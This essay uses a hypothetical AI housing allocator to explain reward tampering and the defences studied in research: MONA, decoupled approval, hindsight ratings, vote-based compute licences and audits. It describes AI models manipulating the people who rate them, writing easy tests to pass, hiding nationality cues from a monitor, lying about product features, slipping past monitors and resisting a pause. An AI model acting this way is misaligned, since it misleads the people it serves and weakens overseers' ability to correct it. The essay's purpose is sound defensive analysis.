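That result depends on the outcome measure covering everything tenants care about. Suppose instead that welfare has two parts. The meters record whether rooms are warm and dry, on which the allocator spends *a*. They miss noise, safety on the stairs and how staff treat people, on which it spends *b*:

welfare = 3.2√a + 2.4√b

An honest allocator would spend 64 on the first part and 36 on the second, and welfare would again be 40. The survey covers both parts and the meters cover only the first, so the score becomes:

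score = 3.2√a + (1 − λ)(2.4√b + 8√y)

| λ | Warm, dry rooms (a) | Everything else (b) | Influence (y) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 80.0 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 57.8 | 24.9 |
| 0.9 | 93.6 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 32.0 |

Now no λ brings welfare above about 32.7. A high λ nearly ends spending on influence, but it also nearly ends spending on stairs and staff, because the only measure that reflects them gets little weight. Raising λ from 0.9 to 1 ends the remaining tampering but leaves tenants slightly worse off.

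The best weight for the survey in this example is 2.4² ÷ (2.4² + k²), or about 8%. It shrinks quickly as influence gets cheaper, but never reaches zero as long as the survey covers something the meters miss. If the 3.2 and the 2.4 were swapped, so that the meters missed the larger part of welfare, even the best weight would give only 26.8. So a city can't solve the problem by adjusting λ alone. It also needs either wider outcome measures or a way of using people's judgement that gives the allocator less reason to distort it.

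### Judging plans by today's rule

A careful choice of weights also achieves little if the allocator can get them changed. Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy called current-reward-function optimisation, in which an agent judges its plans by the scoring rule in force when it makes them. Suppose damp counts for 30 points this year, and the allocator could persuade the city to cut that to 10 next year. An ordinary allocator would add up the points it expects under each year's rule, so the cut would raise its total. An allocator using the remedy would predict what the flats will be like next year and score them by this year's rule, so the cut would not directly raise its score.

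The allocator might still have an indirect reason to care about the rule. Next year's decisions will follow next year's rule, so an allocator that takes this into account will want to keep the current one. In one version of the diamonds-and-rocks game, the initial rule rewards rocks by mistake, and the agent can get it corrected by visiting the user. An agent that plans around its own future behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as if it will always follow today's rule, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

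A city would normally want the second kind of agent, because the city will need to correct its own mistakes. The drawback is that this agent prepares poorly for changes to its rule. If tenants are about to vote on whether heating should come before lifts, the allocator will keep installing lifts until the vote and may then abandon them half built. The design also assumes that the rule affects the world only through what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without this assumption, an agent might change its rule to convince others that it will cooperate. A published housing rule may well violate the assumption, since contractors will read it and adjust their bids.

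Two proposed designs let an agent prepare for new priorities without steering them. In one, direct learning, the agent treats what people want as a fact it can learn about but not change, and it uses votes and ratings as evidence. It gains nothing by swaying a vote, because a swayed vote is worse evidence. But the designer has to specify how people's wants lead to their votes, and the agent can never check that specification against what people actually want. If the specification doesn't allow for manipulation, the agent may treat a manipulated vote as a sincere one. It may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative, or seek information by unpleasant means, such as interrogating people.

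The alternative uses the rule that the city would have adopted if the allocator had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as making repairs and sending no letters. If tenants would then have voted to put heating first, the allocator puts heating first, even if its letters have turned the actual vote towards lifts. The allocator has to estimate a vote that never happened, which it can do only if people form their opinions in a stable way that it can learn. This method also ignores real changes of mind that would not have happened without the allocator.

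These designs protect the rule from redesign, but today's rule still counts tomorrow's survey answers, so the allocator can still raise its score by persuading the people surveyed. To address false inputs, Everitt and colleagues discuss scoring an agent on what it believes about the world. If an allocator's own damp meters lead it to predict that a wall is wet, a belief-based score would use that prediction even if the tenant, reassured by a letter, reports that the wall is fine. This requires reading the allocator's beliefs correctly, and the allocator may score well by entering internal states that the rule misinterprets. The design also needs observations that eventually reveal the truth, such as damp readings, and no comparable measurement exists for loneliness.

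### Asking about one action while taking another

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tried to protect the answers themselves with a method called decoupled approval. The agent chooses two actions independently, carries out one, asks people what they think of the other, and learns only from that answer.

Suppose the allocator can either repair a flat, which tenants rate 6 out of 10, or send a flattering letter, which they rate 3. While a letter is fresh in their minds, tenants add 4 points to anything the city asks about. An ordinary allocator asks about the action it has just taken, so it gets 6 for a repair and 7 for a letter, and learns to send letters. Under decoupled approval, the action it asks about doesn't depend on the one it has just taken. If it sends letters half the time, repairs average 8 and letters average 5. Both averages are 2 points higher because of the letters, so repairs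 still rate higher.

This works because the letter affects every answer equally, as the paper's proofs assume. If the letter instead praised letters and raised only their rating, from 3 to 10, letters would average 6.5 and repairs 6. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't fit their assumption. Their method protects against an allocator that makes tenants generally cheerful, but not against one that argues for a particular policy. In their experiments in a simulated 3D world, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well.

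Decoupled approval is also harder for the public. A tenant can rate a finished repair by looking at it, but has to predict how a proposed repair will turn out. The proofs assume that people's approval already accurately accounts for long-term consequences.

### Approving each step in advance

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a related method for plans that take several steps. It removes the credit that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action for rewards that arrive later. An overseer instead judges how useful each step looks for the future, without seeing what it leads to, and the agent learns only from that judgement and the immediate reward.

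Suppose the allocator helps to draft the tenant survey in spring, and the city scores the answers in autumn. An ordinary allocator can learn to draft easy questions, because its reward for drafting includes the autumn ratings. With MONA, that reward depends only on the overseer's judgment of the questions. The allocator therefore no longer gains by acting now to raise a later score, whether by redesigning the feedback channel, slowly lowering expectations or building up trust to use later.

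Farquhar and colleagues tested almost exactly this with a language model that first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its poor code passed. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests the researchers held back.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, although the researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time. The ordinary model never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then based its decision on the tone. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality, while the model trained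 with MONA was about as accurate as possible without it. Both experiments had only two steps. A third experiment, with longer sequences, gave a similar result in a simple grid game where the agent could block a camera that its reward depended on.

The drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that nobody can recognise as good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A housing allocator might similarly get no credit for closing a depot this year to pay for far more repairs in three years. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems were too weak to justify this drawback.

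MONA also doesn't prevent tampering within a single step. The allocator is rewarded as much as before for a single persuasive letter that immediately earns a high rating, and it can still gain by misleading the overseer about where a step will lead. The city should therefore make each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate properly.

### Waiting for the results

People who judge in advance rely on their expectations, which an AI can inflate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead ask for a rating after people have seen how things turned out. Since real outcomes may take years or do harm, they use a second model to simulate what happens next and show the evaluator the result before the rating.

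Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shop assistants, with a larger model playing the customers. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement was worth −1, no purchase was worth 0, and a suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on the price. When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one case the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating the assistant, satisfaction and real value both rose. They report that this method also did better in a study with human participants.

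A city can do much of this without a simulator, by asking residents about their heating in April rather than right after the allocator's autumn newsletter. For a pension, it could show a 30-year-old a simulated payment at 65 before she rates the scheme. Persuasive promises then have much less effect on the ratings. Waiting for real outcomes delays the feedback, while using simulated ones makes it depend on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes give an AI no reason to mislead a customer, as long as the mistakes don't depend on what the AI told the customer. They are right about that, but an allocator could still learn to pick the pension funds that the simulator happens to overrate.

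The two methods lead to opposite recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues say that approval shouldn't depend on outcomes, and their experiment supports this. They had a fixed copy of the loan model finish each case and used the result to score the summary. Hidden references to nationality came back, because the summary's tone could steer the copy too. Farquhar and colleagues expect foresight, combined with other checks on single steps, to be safer for AI that is much more capable than people.

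Whether to approve an action in advance or wait to judge its results depends largely on what the allocator can do between the action and the judgement. Waiting is better when the result is physical and arrives soon, such as whether a boiler lasted the winter. When results take years, an allocator that talks to tenants every week has plenty of time to change how they will judge the results, so approval in advance is safer. The city could use both for a new heating policy, with an overseer approving it in advance and tenants reporting on it in April, provided that the April reports don't affect how the allocator learns to design policies. Excluding the reports from that learning would give up some of the benefit of hindsight, but the city could still use them to check how well its overseer had predicted the results.

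### A vote that releases computing power

People could also decide in advance whether the AI may operate, and settle payments afterwards based on independently confirmed outcomes. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes such a system, in which people vote to give an AI agent computing power for a limited period. The proposal is a mathematical model, and the paper reports no trial of it.

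Each verified person has an amount of a special currency and can spend it on letting the agent run or on stopping it. The agent has none. The system adds up each side's contributions, *c*, like this:

support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If five people each spend 4 in favour, their support is (5 × √4)² = 100. If one person spends 36 against, the opposition is (√36)² = 36. The opponent has spent almost twice as much as the five supporters combined, but the agent still runs, because support grows with the number of backers as well as how much they spend.

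To start, the agent needs a minimum level of support and a clear lead over the opposition. It can then continue with a smaller lead. A bigger lead releases more computing power, up to a safety limit that no vote can raise. A signed licence sets how much computing power the agent may use and for how long, and the chips stop when either runs out.

After the run, hardware can confirm facts such as which model ran and how much computing power it used. It can't confirm whether the agent did harm, so an audit or something like a court has to decide that, with a right of appeal. If the finding of harm stands, the company or body that deployed the agent forfeits a bond, and the money goes only to people who objected and were harmed. Unfortunately, a tenant whom the allocator had talked out of objecting would get nothing, however badly it then treated her.

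Chandra and colleagues say the system suits agents with a definable community, reversible effects, real disagreement about whether they should run, and results somebody can check. The agent must also run repeatedly, and doing more must require more computing power. They rate allocating a city's or power grid's resources as a strong fit, because it is easy to check whether the lights stayed on. Delivering public benefits is a medium fit, as is moderating an online community, where people disagree about what counts as harm. They exclude irreversible or catastrophic risks, and say the system is unsuitable where harm is diffuse, delayed or disputed.

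By that standard, a housing allocator would qualify for boiler repairs but not for pension investment or the replacement of water mains. An allocator that supplies essentials is also hard to stop in practice. If nobody else can run the heating in January, tenants may vote to keep an allocator they distrust. Chandra and colleagues recommend a pause and review rather than an instant shutdown, but a city would also need a substitute ready to take over.

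### An AI that shapes its own electorate

Confirmed outcomes affect who pays afterwards, but the vote comes first, so an allocator that charms tenants before the vote gets its computing power whatever happens later. It can then use some of that power to charm them again. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. Unlike a bridge proposed through ordinary crowdfunding, an allocator can talk to the people who decide whether to fund it.

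Chandra and colleagues set a target called δ-robustness. A system is δ-robust if manipulation that changes how much people value the agent by at most δ doesn't change the decision. They don't show how to achieve this. Their partial safeguards are to settle payments on confirmed outcomes, keep the agent's operation separate from its governance, and allow a pause with a fair review.

The voting formula may make the problem worse. The same five supporters have a combined support of 100. If the allocator persuades one of them to spend 5 more, support rises to 121. If it instead persuades five indifferent people to spend 1 each, support rises to 225. The formula stops a rich minority from buying the result, but it rewards persuading many people slightly, which an AI that can write to every household can do easily.

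The city could require a wide lead. Suppose 2,000 people each spend 1, and they are evenly divided. Moving *n* opponents to the other side creates a lead of 4,000 × *n*. If the city requires a lead of 800,000, the allocator has to convert 200 people, or a tenth of the electorate. But this also blocks any agent whose honest support is below 60%. Nor can any threshold meet the target in full, because some possible electorate will fall just short of it, and a very small amount of persuasion would push that electorate over. A system that uses only votes can't distinguish that electorate from one that was honestly just above the threshold. It would need other evidence, such as how people vote when the allocator hasn't contacted them.

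### Freezing preferences or shaping them

Chandra and colleagues want decisions to follow people's unmanipulated values. But people's values change all the time, partly because of what others tell them, and some of those changes are improvements. An allocator could shape people's preferences to suit itself if it is allowed to influence them, but forbidding that influence could lead it to freeze those preferences as they are.

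*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this dilemma formally. It replaces the usual fixed reward function with several, each representing how a person would judge events in a particular state of mind. The AI's actions can move the person from one state of mind to another, so the designer has to choose which state's judgements count.

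The open campaign for cooler homes shows what is at stake. Suppose flats would stay at 20 degrees without the allocator, and that a campaign would change tenants' standards after one year. Invented annual ratings might be:

| | By the old standards | By the new standards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep flats at 20 degrees | 8 | 5 |
| Campaign, with flats at 16 degrees | 3 | 9 |

Over ten years, the allocator's best choice depends on which standards the city uses:

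| Standards that count | Total for 20 degrees | Total for the campaign | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those tenants hold each year | 80 | 84 | Campaign |
| Those they hold at the end | 80 | 90 | Campaign |
| Those they held at the start | 80 | 30 | 20 degrees |

A normal annual survey uses the standards people hold that year, so it rewards the campaign. Judging in hindsight rewards it even more, because by the end the allocator has chosen who will look back. Waiting for results protects people from false promises about a fixed goal, but not from a change in the goal.

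Using the standards people held at the start works badly if neglect had already lowered them. The city has a block whose previous landlord neglected it for decades, and its tenants already regard 16 degrees as normal and would call 20 wasteful. An allocator bound by those standards would leave their homes cold, and if the tenants began to change their minds, it would have a reason to talk them out of it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking the tenants again every few years might not end it, because they would repeat the preferences the AI had preserved.

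Starting standards don't even rule out influence. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

A short planning horizon isn't a reliable solution either. In the heating example, the allocator gains from the campaign only if it plans more than six years ahead, so a shorter horizon prevents the campaign. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets attention today and loses readers' trust later. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account. MONA, which is short-sighted, therefore needs an overseer who notices such delayed harms.

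They compare eight objectives and find that each either gives the AI a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or is too cautious to be practical. Their most cautious proposal allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as with no AI. The campaign fails this test because tenants with the old standards prefer 20 degrees. Insulation could pass it, since it keeps flats warm for those who want warmth and saves fuel for those who dislike waste.

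An allocator that followed this rule would do no harm by anybody's standards, but it might do very little. The rule would forbid a campaign against smoking as long as some possible version of a smoker preferred to be left alone. The paper uses deliberately simple examples and assumes that the designer knows every possible version of a person and how each would judge events, which nobody knows in reality. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the dilemma remains even with perfect information.

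The ratings alone can't show which changes are legitimate. If the same table of ratings described a campaign that taught tenants to stop burning coal indoors, most people would call it education. Legitimacy depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as whether the campaign was truthful, whether anyone could respond to it, and who gained from it.

The allocator shouldn't make that judgement, because it gains from one of the answers. A workable arrangement would let it inform tenants freely but require a citizens' panel to approve any attempt to change what they want. The panel should decide before the campaign starts, while its members still hold their old standards, and should include people from places like the neglected block, whose standards are already low. The approval should expire after a year or two. Until it is renewed, the city can keep scoring the flats by both the old and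 the new standards, so that a rise under one doesn't hide a fall under the other.

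## Checking for tampering while the system runs

Careful rules about weights and approval can still fail once the allocator starts work. A new tool, a new duty or another round of training may open a path to the score that nobody drew in the diagram. The city therefore needs an auditor who looks for tampering every quarter. The auditor's work has five steps:

1. Write down in advance how the measures should move together.
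2. Compare what people report with outcomes that the allocator doesn't measure.
3. Test the allocator's influence by experiment.
4. Trace any gap to a cause.
5. Decide what happens next, under rules that the city set beforehand.

### Writing down what to expect

Suppose the auditor records that, in the five winters before the allocator was introduced, satisfaction fell by about 2 points for every degree that flats were colder. If flats are 1.5 degrees colder next winter, satisfaction should fall by about 3 points. If it rises by 4 instead, the auditor has a gap of about 7 points to explain. Without the earlier record, the auditor could easily attribute the rise to politer repair crews.

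The auditor also has to record how much each relation varies in ordinary years, because some checks will fail by chance. If an honest allocator faces twelve independent checks each quarter, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm per quarter. If the auditor acts only when the same check fails two quarters running, the chance drops to about 3%. This delays action by three months, which is reasonable for a satisfaction score but not for gas leaks.

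The auditor can leave a sealed copy of the expected relations with a court or a university and publish it at the end of the year, to prove that it didn't invent them afterwards. Publishing them at the start would also prove this, but it would let the allocator work out how far it could tamper without setting off an alarm. Legitimate changes will make some relations out of date. If the city is about to insulate 5,000 flats, for example, the auditor should revise the forecast before the work starts.

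### Night-time lights and official growth

In the best-known test of this kind, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares governments' own growth figures with the light that satellites recorded at night. Light tends to increase with economic activity, and a government can't easily fake it.

Lights and GDP don't grow at the same pace even in an honest country, so Martinez looked for a difference between countries. In simplified form:

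reported growth = (β + δ × autocracy) × growth in lights

Here β is the usual link between lights and reported growth, autocracy is 1 for an autocracy and 0 for a democracy, and δ is the extra growth that autocracies report for the same growth in lights. If β were 0.3 and lights grew by 10%, a democracy would report growth of 3%. An autocracy that reported 4.05% would be reporting 35% more growth than the democracy.

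The 35% figure is Martinez's estimate of how much autocracies overstate yearly growth. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title, the estimate is based on 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, and an overstatement of that size would turn true growth of 2% into reported growth of 2.7%.

The estimate depends on the assumption that, without manipulation, the link between lights and GDP would be the same however democratic a country is. An earlier working paper, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), tests several reasons why the link might differ, including differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and the ability to collect statistics. None explained the gap.

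The circumstances in which the gap appeared are more convincing evidence of exaggeration. The gap was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. Among countries that had been poor enough to qualify for certain aid, the gap appeared only after they became too rich to receive that aid. It appeared in figures for investment and government spending, which rely on the government's own information, but not in those for private consumption, exports or imports. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that third parties can check.

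An auditor can look for the same pattern inside an allocator's reports. The gas company can confirm how many boilers the allocator replaced, but perhaps nobody else counts the broken lights on staircases. If the boiler figures are accurate but inspectors always find more broken lights than the allocator reported, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, especially if the gap grows just before the city sets the next budget.

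The lights themselves are an imperfect measure. *A Test of DMSP and VIIRS Night Lights Data for Estimating GDP* (Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson, 2019) lists several flaws in the older satellite data, which Martinez used: the images are blurred, very bright places look the same, and changes in the sensors make it hard to compare one year with another. Newer sensors may not solve this. Gibson (2025) found that they didn't consistently predict local economic conditions better, that they captured farming poorly, and that surveys were still necessary.

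Researchers also disagree about what the lights show. Martinez's working paper finds substantial exaggeration in China's figures, but Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used lights to weight various Chinese economic indicators, and their results suggest that growth was higher than the government reported. The comparison with democracies is open to question too, because Chan finds that democracies also over-report growth, and that an overstatement of about 1% came before a rise of about 0.5% in support for the governing party. If democracies exaggerate too, Martinez's method measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate.

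His estimate is an average for a group of governments, and it changed as the work developed. The working paper estimated that the most autocratic countries inflated their growth figures by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. An auditor could therefore use a test like this to decide where to send inspectors, but the result would be weak evidence against any one allocator.

An outside measure also works best while nobody is rewarded for its result. Sales of portable heaters might be a good check on whether flats are warm. But if the allocator supplied the shops and learned that heater sales affected its score, it could stop sending them heaters.

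### Too many results just inside the target

Another test needs only the allocator's own records. If the allocator has seven days to close a complaint, the number of cases it closes should change fairly smoothly from one day to the next. Suppose it closes 300 cases on the fifth day, 290 on the sixth, 900 on the seventh and 40 on the eighth. That is about 600 more closures than expected on the last day allowed.

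In Gujarat, a cluster of pollution readings just under the limit proved false reporting only because engineering colleges had repeated the measurements. Without a second measurement, a cluster proves only that people were trying to meet the target. English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and they moved many out of the department just before the deadline. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found that the target distorted some medical decisions but also shortened waits, and estimated that it reduced deaths among affected patients by 14%.

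The auditor can find out which kind of cluster it has found by checking how many of the closed faults return. If 10% of the faults closed on the fifth day return within a year, but 45% of those closed on the seventh day do, the allocator was closing cases without repairing much. If the two rates are the same, the crews probably just hurried. A sophisticated allocator could avoid the test by spreading its false closures evenly over the week, so a record without clusters is only weak evidence of honesty.

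### Testing the allocator's messages

Records alone can't show how tenants would have answered without the allocator's messages. To find out, the city can block those messages for a randomly chosen holdout group. Suppose that three months later, 80% of 1,500 people who received messages say they are satisfied, against 74% of 1,500 in the holdout group. Chance decided who was in each group, so their flats should be about equally good, and the messages probably caused the 6-point gap. The margin of error is:

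1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,500 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.03

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 3 to 9 points.

This shows that the messages influenced people, but not that the messages misled them. To help find out whether they did, the city writes a plain notice with the same facts and sends it to a third group of 1,500 people instead of the allocator's version. If 79% of this group are satisfied, the facts alone could account for most of the gap. If only 75% are, the auditor should look closely at how the allocator presents those facts.

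The test can also miss tailored messages. If these raise satisfaction by 50 points among 2% of tenants, the overall figure rises by just 1 point. To measure that with a margin of error of 1 point instead of 3, the city would need nine times as many people, or 13,500 in each group. The two groups together would take in about two-thirds of its 40,000 households. It is more practical to choose likely targets in advance, such as people who live alone, and survey more of them.

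Tenants in the holdout group talk to neighbours who received the messages, and this spillover makes the gap smaller than the messages' real effect. If a third of the effect reaches the holdout group, the real effect is 9 points, and only 71% of tenants would have been satisfied if nobody had received messages. The city can reduce spillover by holding out whole buildings, but this makes the estimate less precise because neighbours tend to give similar answers. With 30 people from each of 50 buildings in each group, and a modest correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' answers, the same 6-point gap has a confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points.

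Even holding out whole buildings can't protect against influence that reaches everyone, such as a television broadcast. To detect that influence, the city would need to compare itself with a place the allocator doesn't serve. A new holdout group also doesn't reveal what the allocator persuaded people of last year, since its members still remember those messages.

The allocator may also learn who is in the holdout group. It could then repair their flats first, so that 79% of them are satisfied without any messages. The gap would shrink to 1 point, with an interval of about −2 to 4, and the auditor might conclude that the messages have no effect. To prevent this, the allocator should write messages for everyone, and a separate system that it can't inspect should decide which to deliver. The allocator might still notice who never replies, so the auditor should regularly change who is in the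 holdout group and compare how quickly each group gets repairs. The city should always send safety notices to everyone.

### When complaints fall faster than problems

An auditor can't use a holdout group to explain a fall in complaints if the cause is a new form or rule that applies to everyone, so the auditor also needs an independent count of problems. For example, complaints might fall by 40% in a year, from 10,000 to 6,000, while an independent survey estimates that problems fell by only 5%, from 50,000 to 47,500.

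| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 50,000 | 47,500 |
| Complaints | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Share reported | 20% | 12.6% |

Complaints are down by 40% and problems by only 5%. If people still reported 20% of problems, the city would have received 9,500 complaints, so 3,500 are missing. A survey error is unlikely to explain the gap, because at a 20% reporting rate, 6,000 complaints would mean 30,000 problems, and the survey would have to have overcounted by 17,500.

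The missing complaints don't yet prove tampering, because several innocent changes could have the same effect.

| Innocent explanation | How the auditor can check it |
|---|---|
| The remaining problems are milder | The survey records how serious each problem is |
| A new computer system merges duplicate complaints | Count every call and message as well as every case |
| Crews find faults before tenants report them | Count repairs that nobody requested |
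| Tenants tell the caretaker instead | Ask in the survey whom they told |
| A storm or a publicity campaign raised complaints in the first year | Compare with several earlier years |
| New tenants don't know about the complaint line | Compare people who lived there in both years |
| The survey now finds problems that it used to miss | Ask some tenants last year's questions |

Arithmetic can rule out some of these as the whole explanation. If tenants report 40% of serious problems and 10% of minor ones, about 16,700 serious and 33,300 minor problems would produce the first year's 10,000 complaints. For a shift to milder problems to explain the second year's 6,000 complaints, the number of serious problems would have to fall by three-quarters, to about 4,200, which a survey should easily detect.

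Some groups complain less than others even where no AI is involved. *Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2021) found that low-income and minority neighbourhoods in Kansas City were less likely to report problems such as bad streets, despite greater need. So a low reporting rate in one district isn't by itself a sign of tampering. The auditor should look for a rate that has changed since the allocator began operating.

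A city without a good survey can use repeated reports of the same incident to estimate how quickly residents report problems. If a second report of a fallen tree typically arrives two days after the first in one area and ten days after it in another, people in the second area are probably slower to make the first report too. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024), in *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing*, applied this method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and more than 900,000 in Chicago, and found substantial differences in reporting speed between neighbourhoods.

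This works only if the first report doesn't stop others from reporting, and if many people can see the problem, as they can with a broken lift but not with damp in a bedroom. An auditor could use reports of broken lifts to find out whether tenants in a building are becoming less willing to complain, provided that the allocator doesn't delete the duplicates.

If innocent explanations don't account for the missing complaints, the auditor looks for when and where they disappeared. Suppose complaints began to fall in March among people who use the online form but not among those who telephone, and the city's log shows that the form became longer that month. The auditor can give the old form back to a random half of tenants. If their complaints recover while everyone else's stay low, the longer form caused the drop. The signs of each kind of tampering described earlier suggest where else to look.

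### Whether the warning comes in time

All of these checks work only if tampering leaves traces while the city can still act on them. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman quoted an earlier warning by Christiano that controlling what sensors receive may be much easier than improving the world they observe. An AI might work with an outside attacker who secretly corrupts a sensor. Christiano replied that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors pass through stages with hints of corruption. A weaker AI could recognise those hints, and the system would get a low reward. He expects this safeguard to fail eventually, but "quite late".

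Shulman also expected people to use fairly well-behaved AI to undo manipulation. Another commenter, SoerenMind, objected that such an AI might pursue the wrong goal when asked how to build better-behaved AI. People would need to be able to check its solutions, and if they could do that, supervising AI would have been relatively easy in the first place.

Donald Hobson, also in the comments, gave an example similar to the housing allocator's six-page form. An AI that has to reduce crime makes the crime report form longer, and reported crime falls, but people quickly realise what it is doing. Hobson argues that people would have to catch and correct the AI many times before it found a method they didn't notice. This is a good reason to expect early warnings, but the process could still end badly, because each correction removes a method that people can detect and leaves the ones they can't.

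*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* similarly argues that people usually notice quickly when a method solves the wrong problem, and gives an example from the early days of computing. The mathematician George Dantzig used his new optimisation method to plan his diet, and the computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he banned vinegar, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. He eventually gave up and ate sensibly. But Dantzig could check each diet before following it. An allocator, unlike his computer, acts on its own plans and can affect how people judge the results.

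Christiano's defence also has a weakness, because it uses warnings of tampering to penalise the AI. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a software executive who rewards staff when fewer error messages appear. Staff fix some faults but merely stop others from producing messages, so those faults stay hidden and uncorrected. The essay argues that training AI on human feedback has the same effect. Suppose 100 versions of an allocator tamper, and a monitor catches 90. If the city discards those 90 and trains new versions from the rest, it is left with the 10 that its monitor can't catch, and the monitor's 90% success rate doesn't apply to them. The auditor should therefore keep some checks out of training, so that no version survives because it passed them.

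A warning also has to persuade people. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, points out that people who think all is well will have excellent statistics to cite, because the AI is optimising them, while their opponents may have only a vague sense that something is wrong. Clarke gives CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and officers' activity, as an example of tampering that people did catch. One year in New York, CompStat showed an 80% fall in crime, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

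Clarke suggests that people catch such things because they can understand human institutions, and that AI may be harder to understand. Rohin Shah, a commenter, disagreed, arguing that researchers can inspect an AI system more thoroughly than a human mind. But he granted that a single system would probably be harder to understand than a whole institution it replaced. Another commenter, Ofer, replied that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, partly because people can question the editor and the editor's colleagues. An allocator that replaces a housing department is closer to the case Shah conceded. It would also leave no staff to describe what they had seen at work, as New York's officers could.

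Christiano and Hobson are probably right about crude tampering, which leaves traces such as longer forms, odd clusters or missing complaints. Persuasion is more likely to escape detection, because the "sensors" are people and each letter they receive may look ordinary. Only comparing them with people who didn't get the letters would reveal the effect.

### What to do when a check fails

The city should decide how it will respond to bad results before the allocator starts work, because officials will later be under pressure to explain them away, especially if the headline figures are good. Clarke likewise recommends setting up, in advance, institutions that can respond to early warnings. Since many alarms will be false, the first response should be cheap, such as another survey or a few dozen inspections. Stronger responses can follow if a second, independent check also finds a problem.

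The strongest measure is a pause. The city can rarely stop everything, because tenants need heating in January, but it can stop the activity under suspicion. It might block the allocator's letters and freeze the complaint form while crews continue with repairs from the last approved list. The allocator has a reason to resist even this. If its letters were raising satisfaction by 6 points, its score will fall when they stop. Clarke expects AI systems to oppose corrections for this reason, and adds that a society that depends on them may lose the skills to replace them. So the city needs its own staff to control the pause, using equipment that the allocator doesn't run. They should also practise running the repairs without the allocator for a week, to find out whether a pause is possible.

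The city can also restore an older feedback channel, with last year's questions, categories and counting rules. It should use the last version from before the trouble began, since a more recent one may already be compromised. A stored copy isn't enough, because telephone lists go out of date and interviewers find other jobs. The city can keep the old channel working by using it to survey 500 households every quarter. The results would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large difference from the new channel. If the allocator stored the old version or chose the 500 households, it could tamper with the old channel too.

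Finally, people have to review what happened and decide whether the allocator may resume. They need to gather evidence themselves, because the allocator could mislead a reviewer who reads only its explanation. They might visit 50 flats chosen at random, question the repair crews and read the original complaints instead of a summary. Like the survey firm, the reviewers shouldn't depend on the allocator for their appointment, pay or homes, and the allocator shouldn't decide when they have seen enough evidence.

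If they find tampering, taking away the access that the allocator used is safer than lowering its score, which may only teach it to hide the tampering better. For example, if the allocator misused its letters to tenants, the city can stop it from sending them and write to tenants itself.
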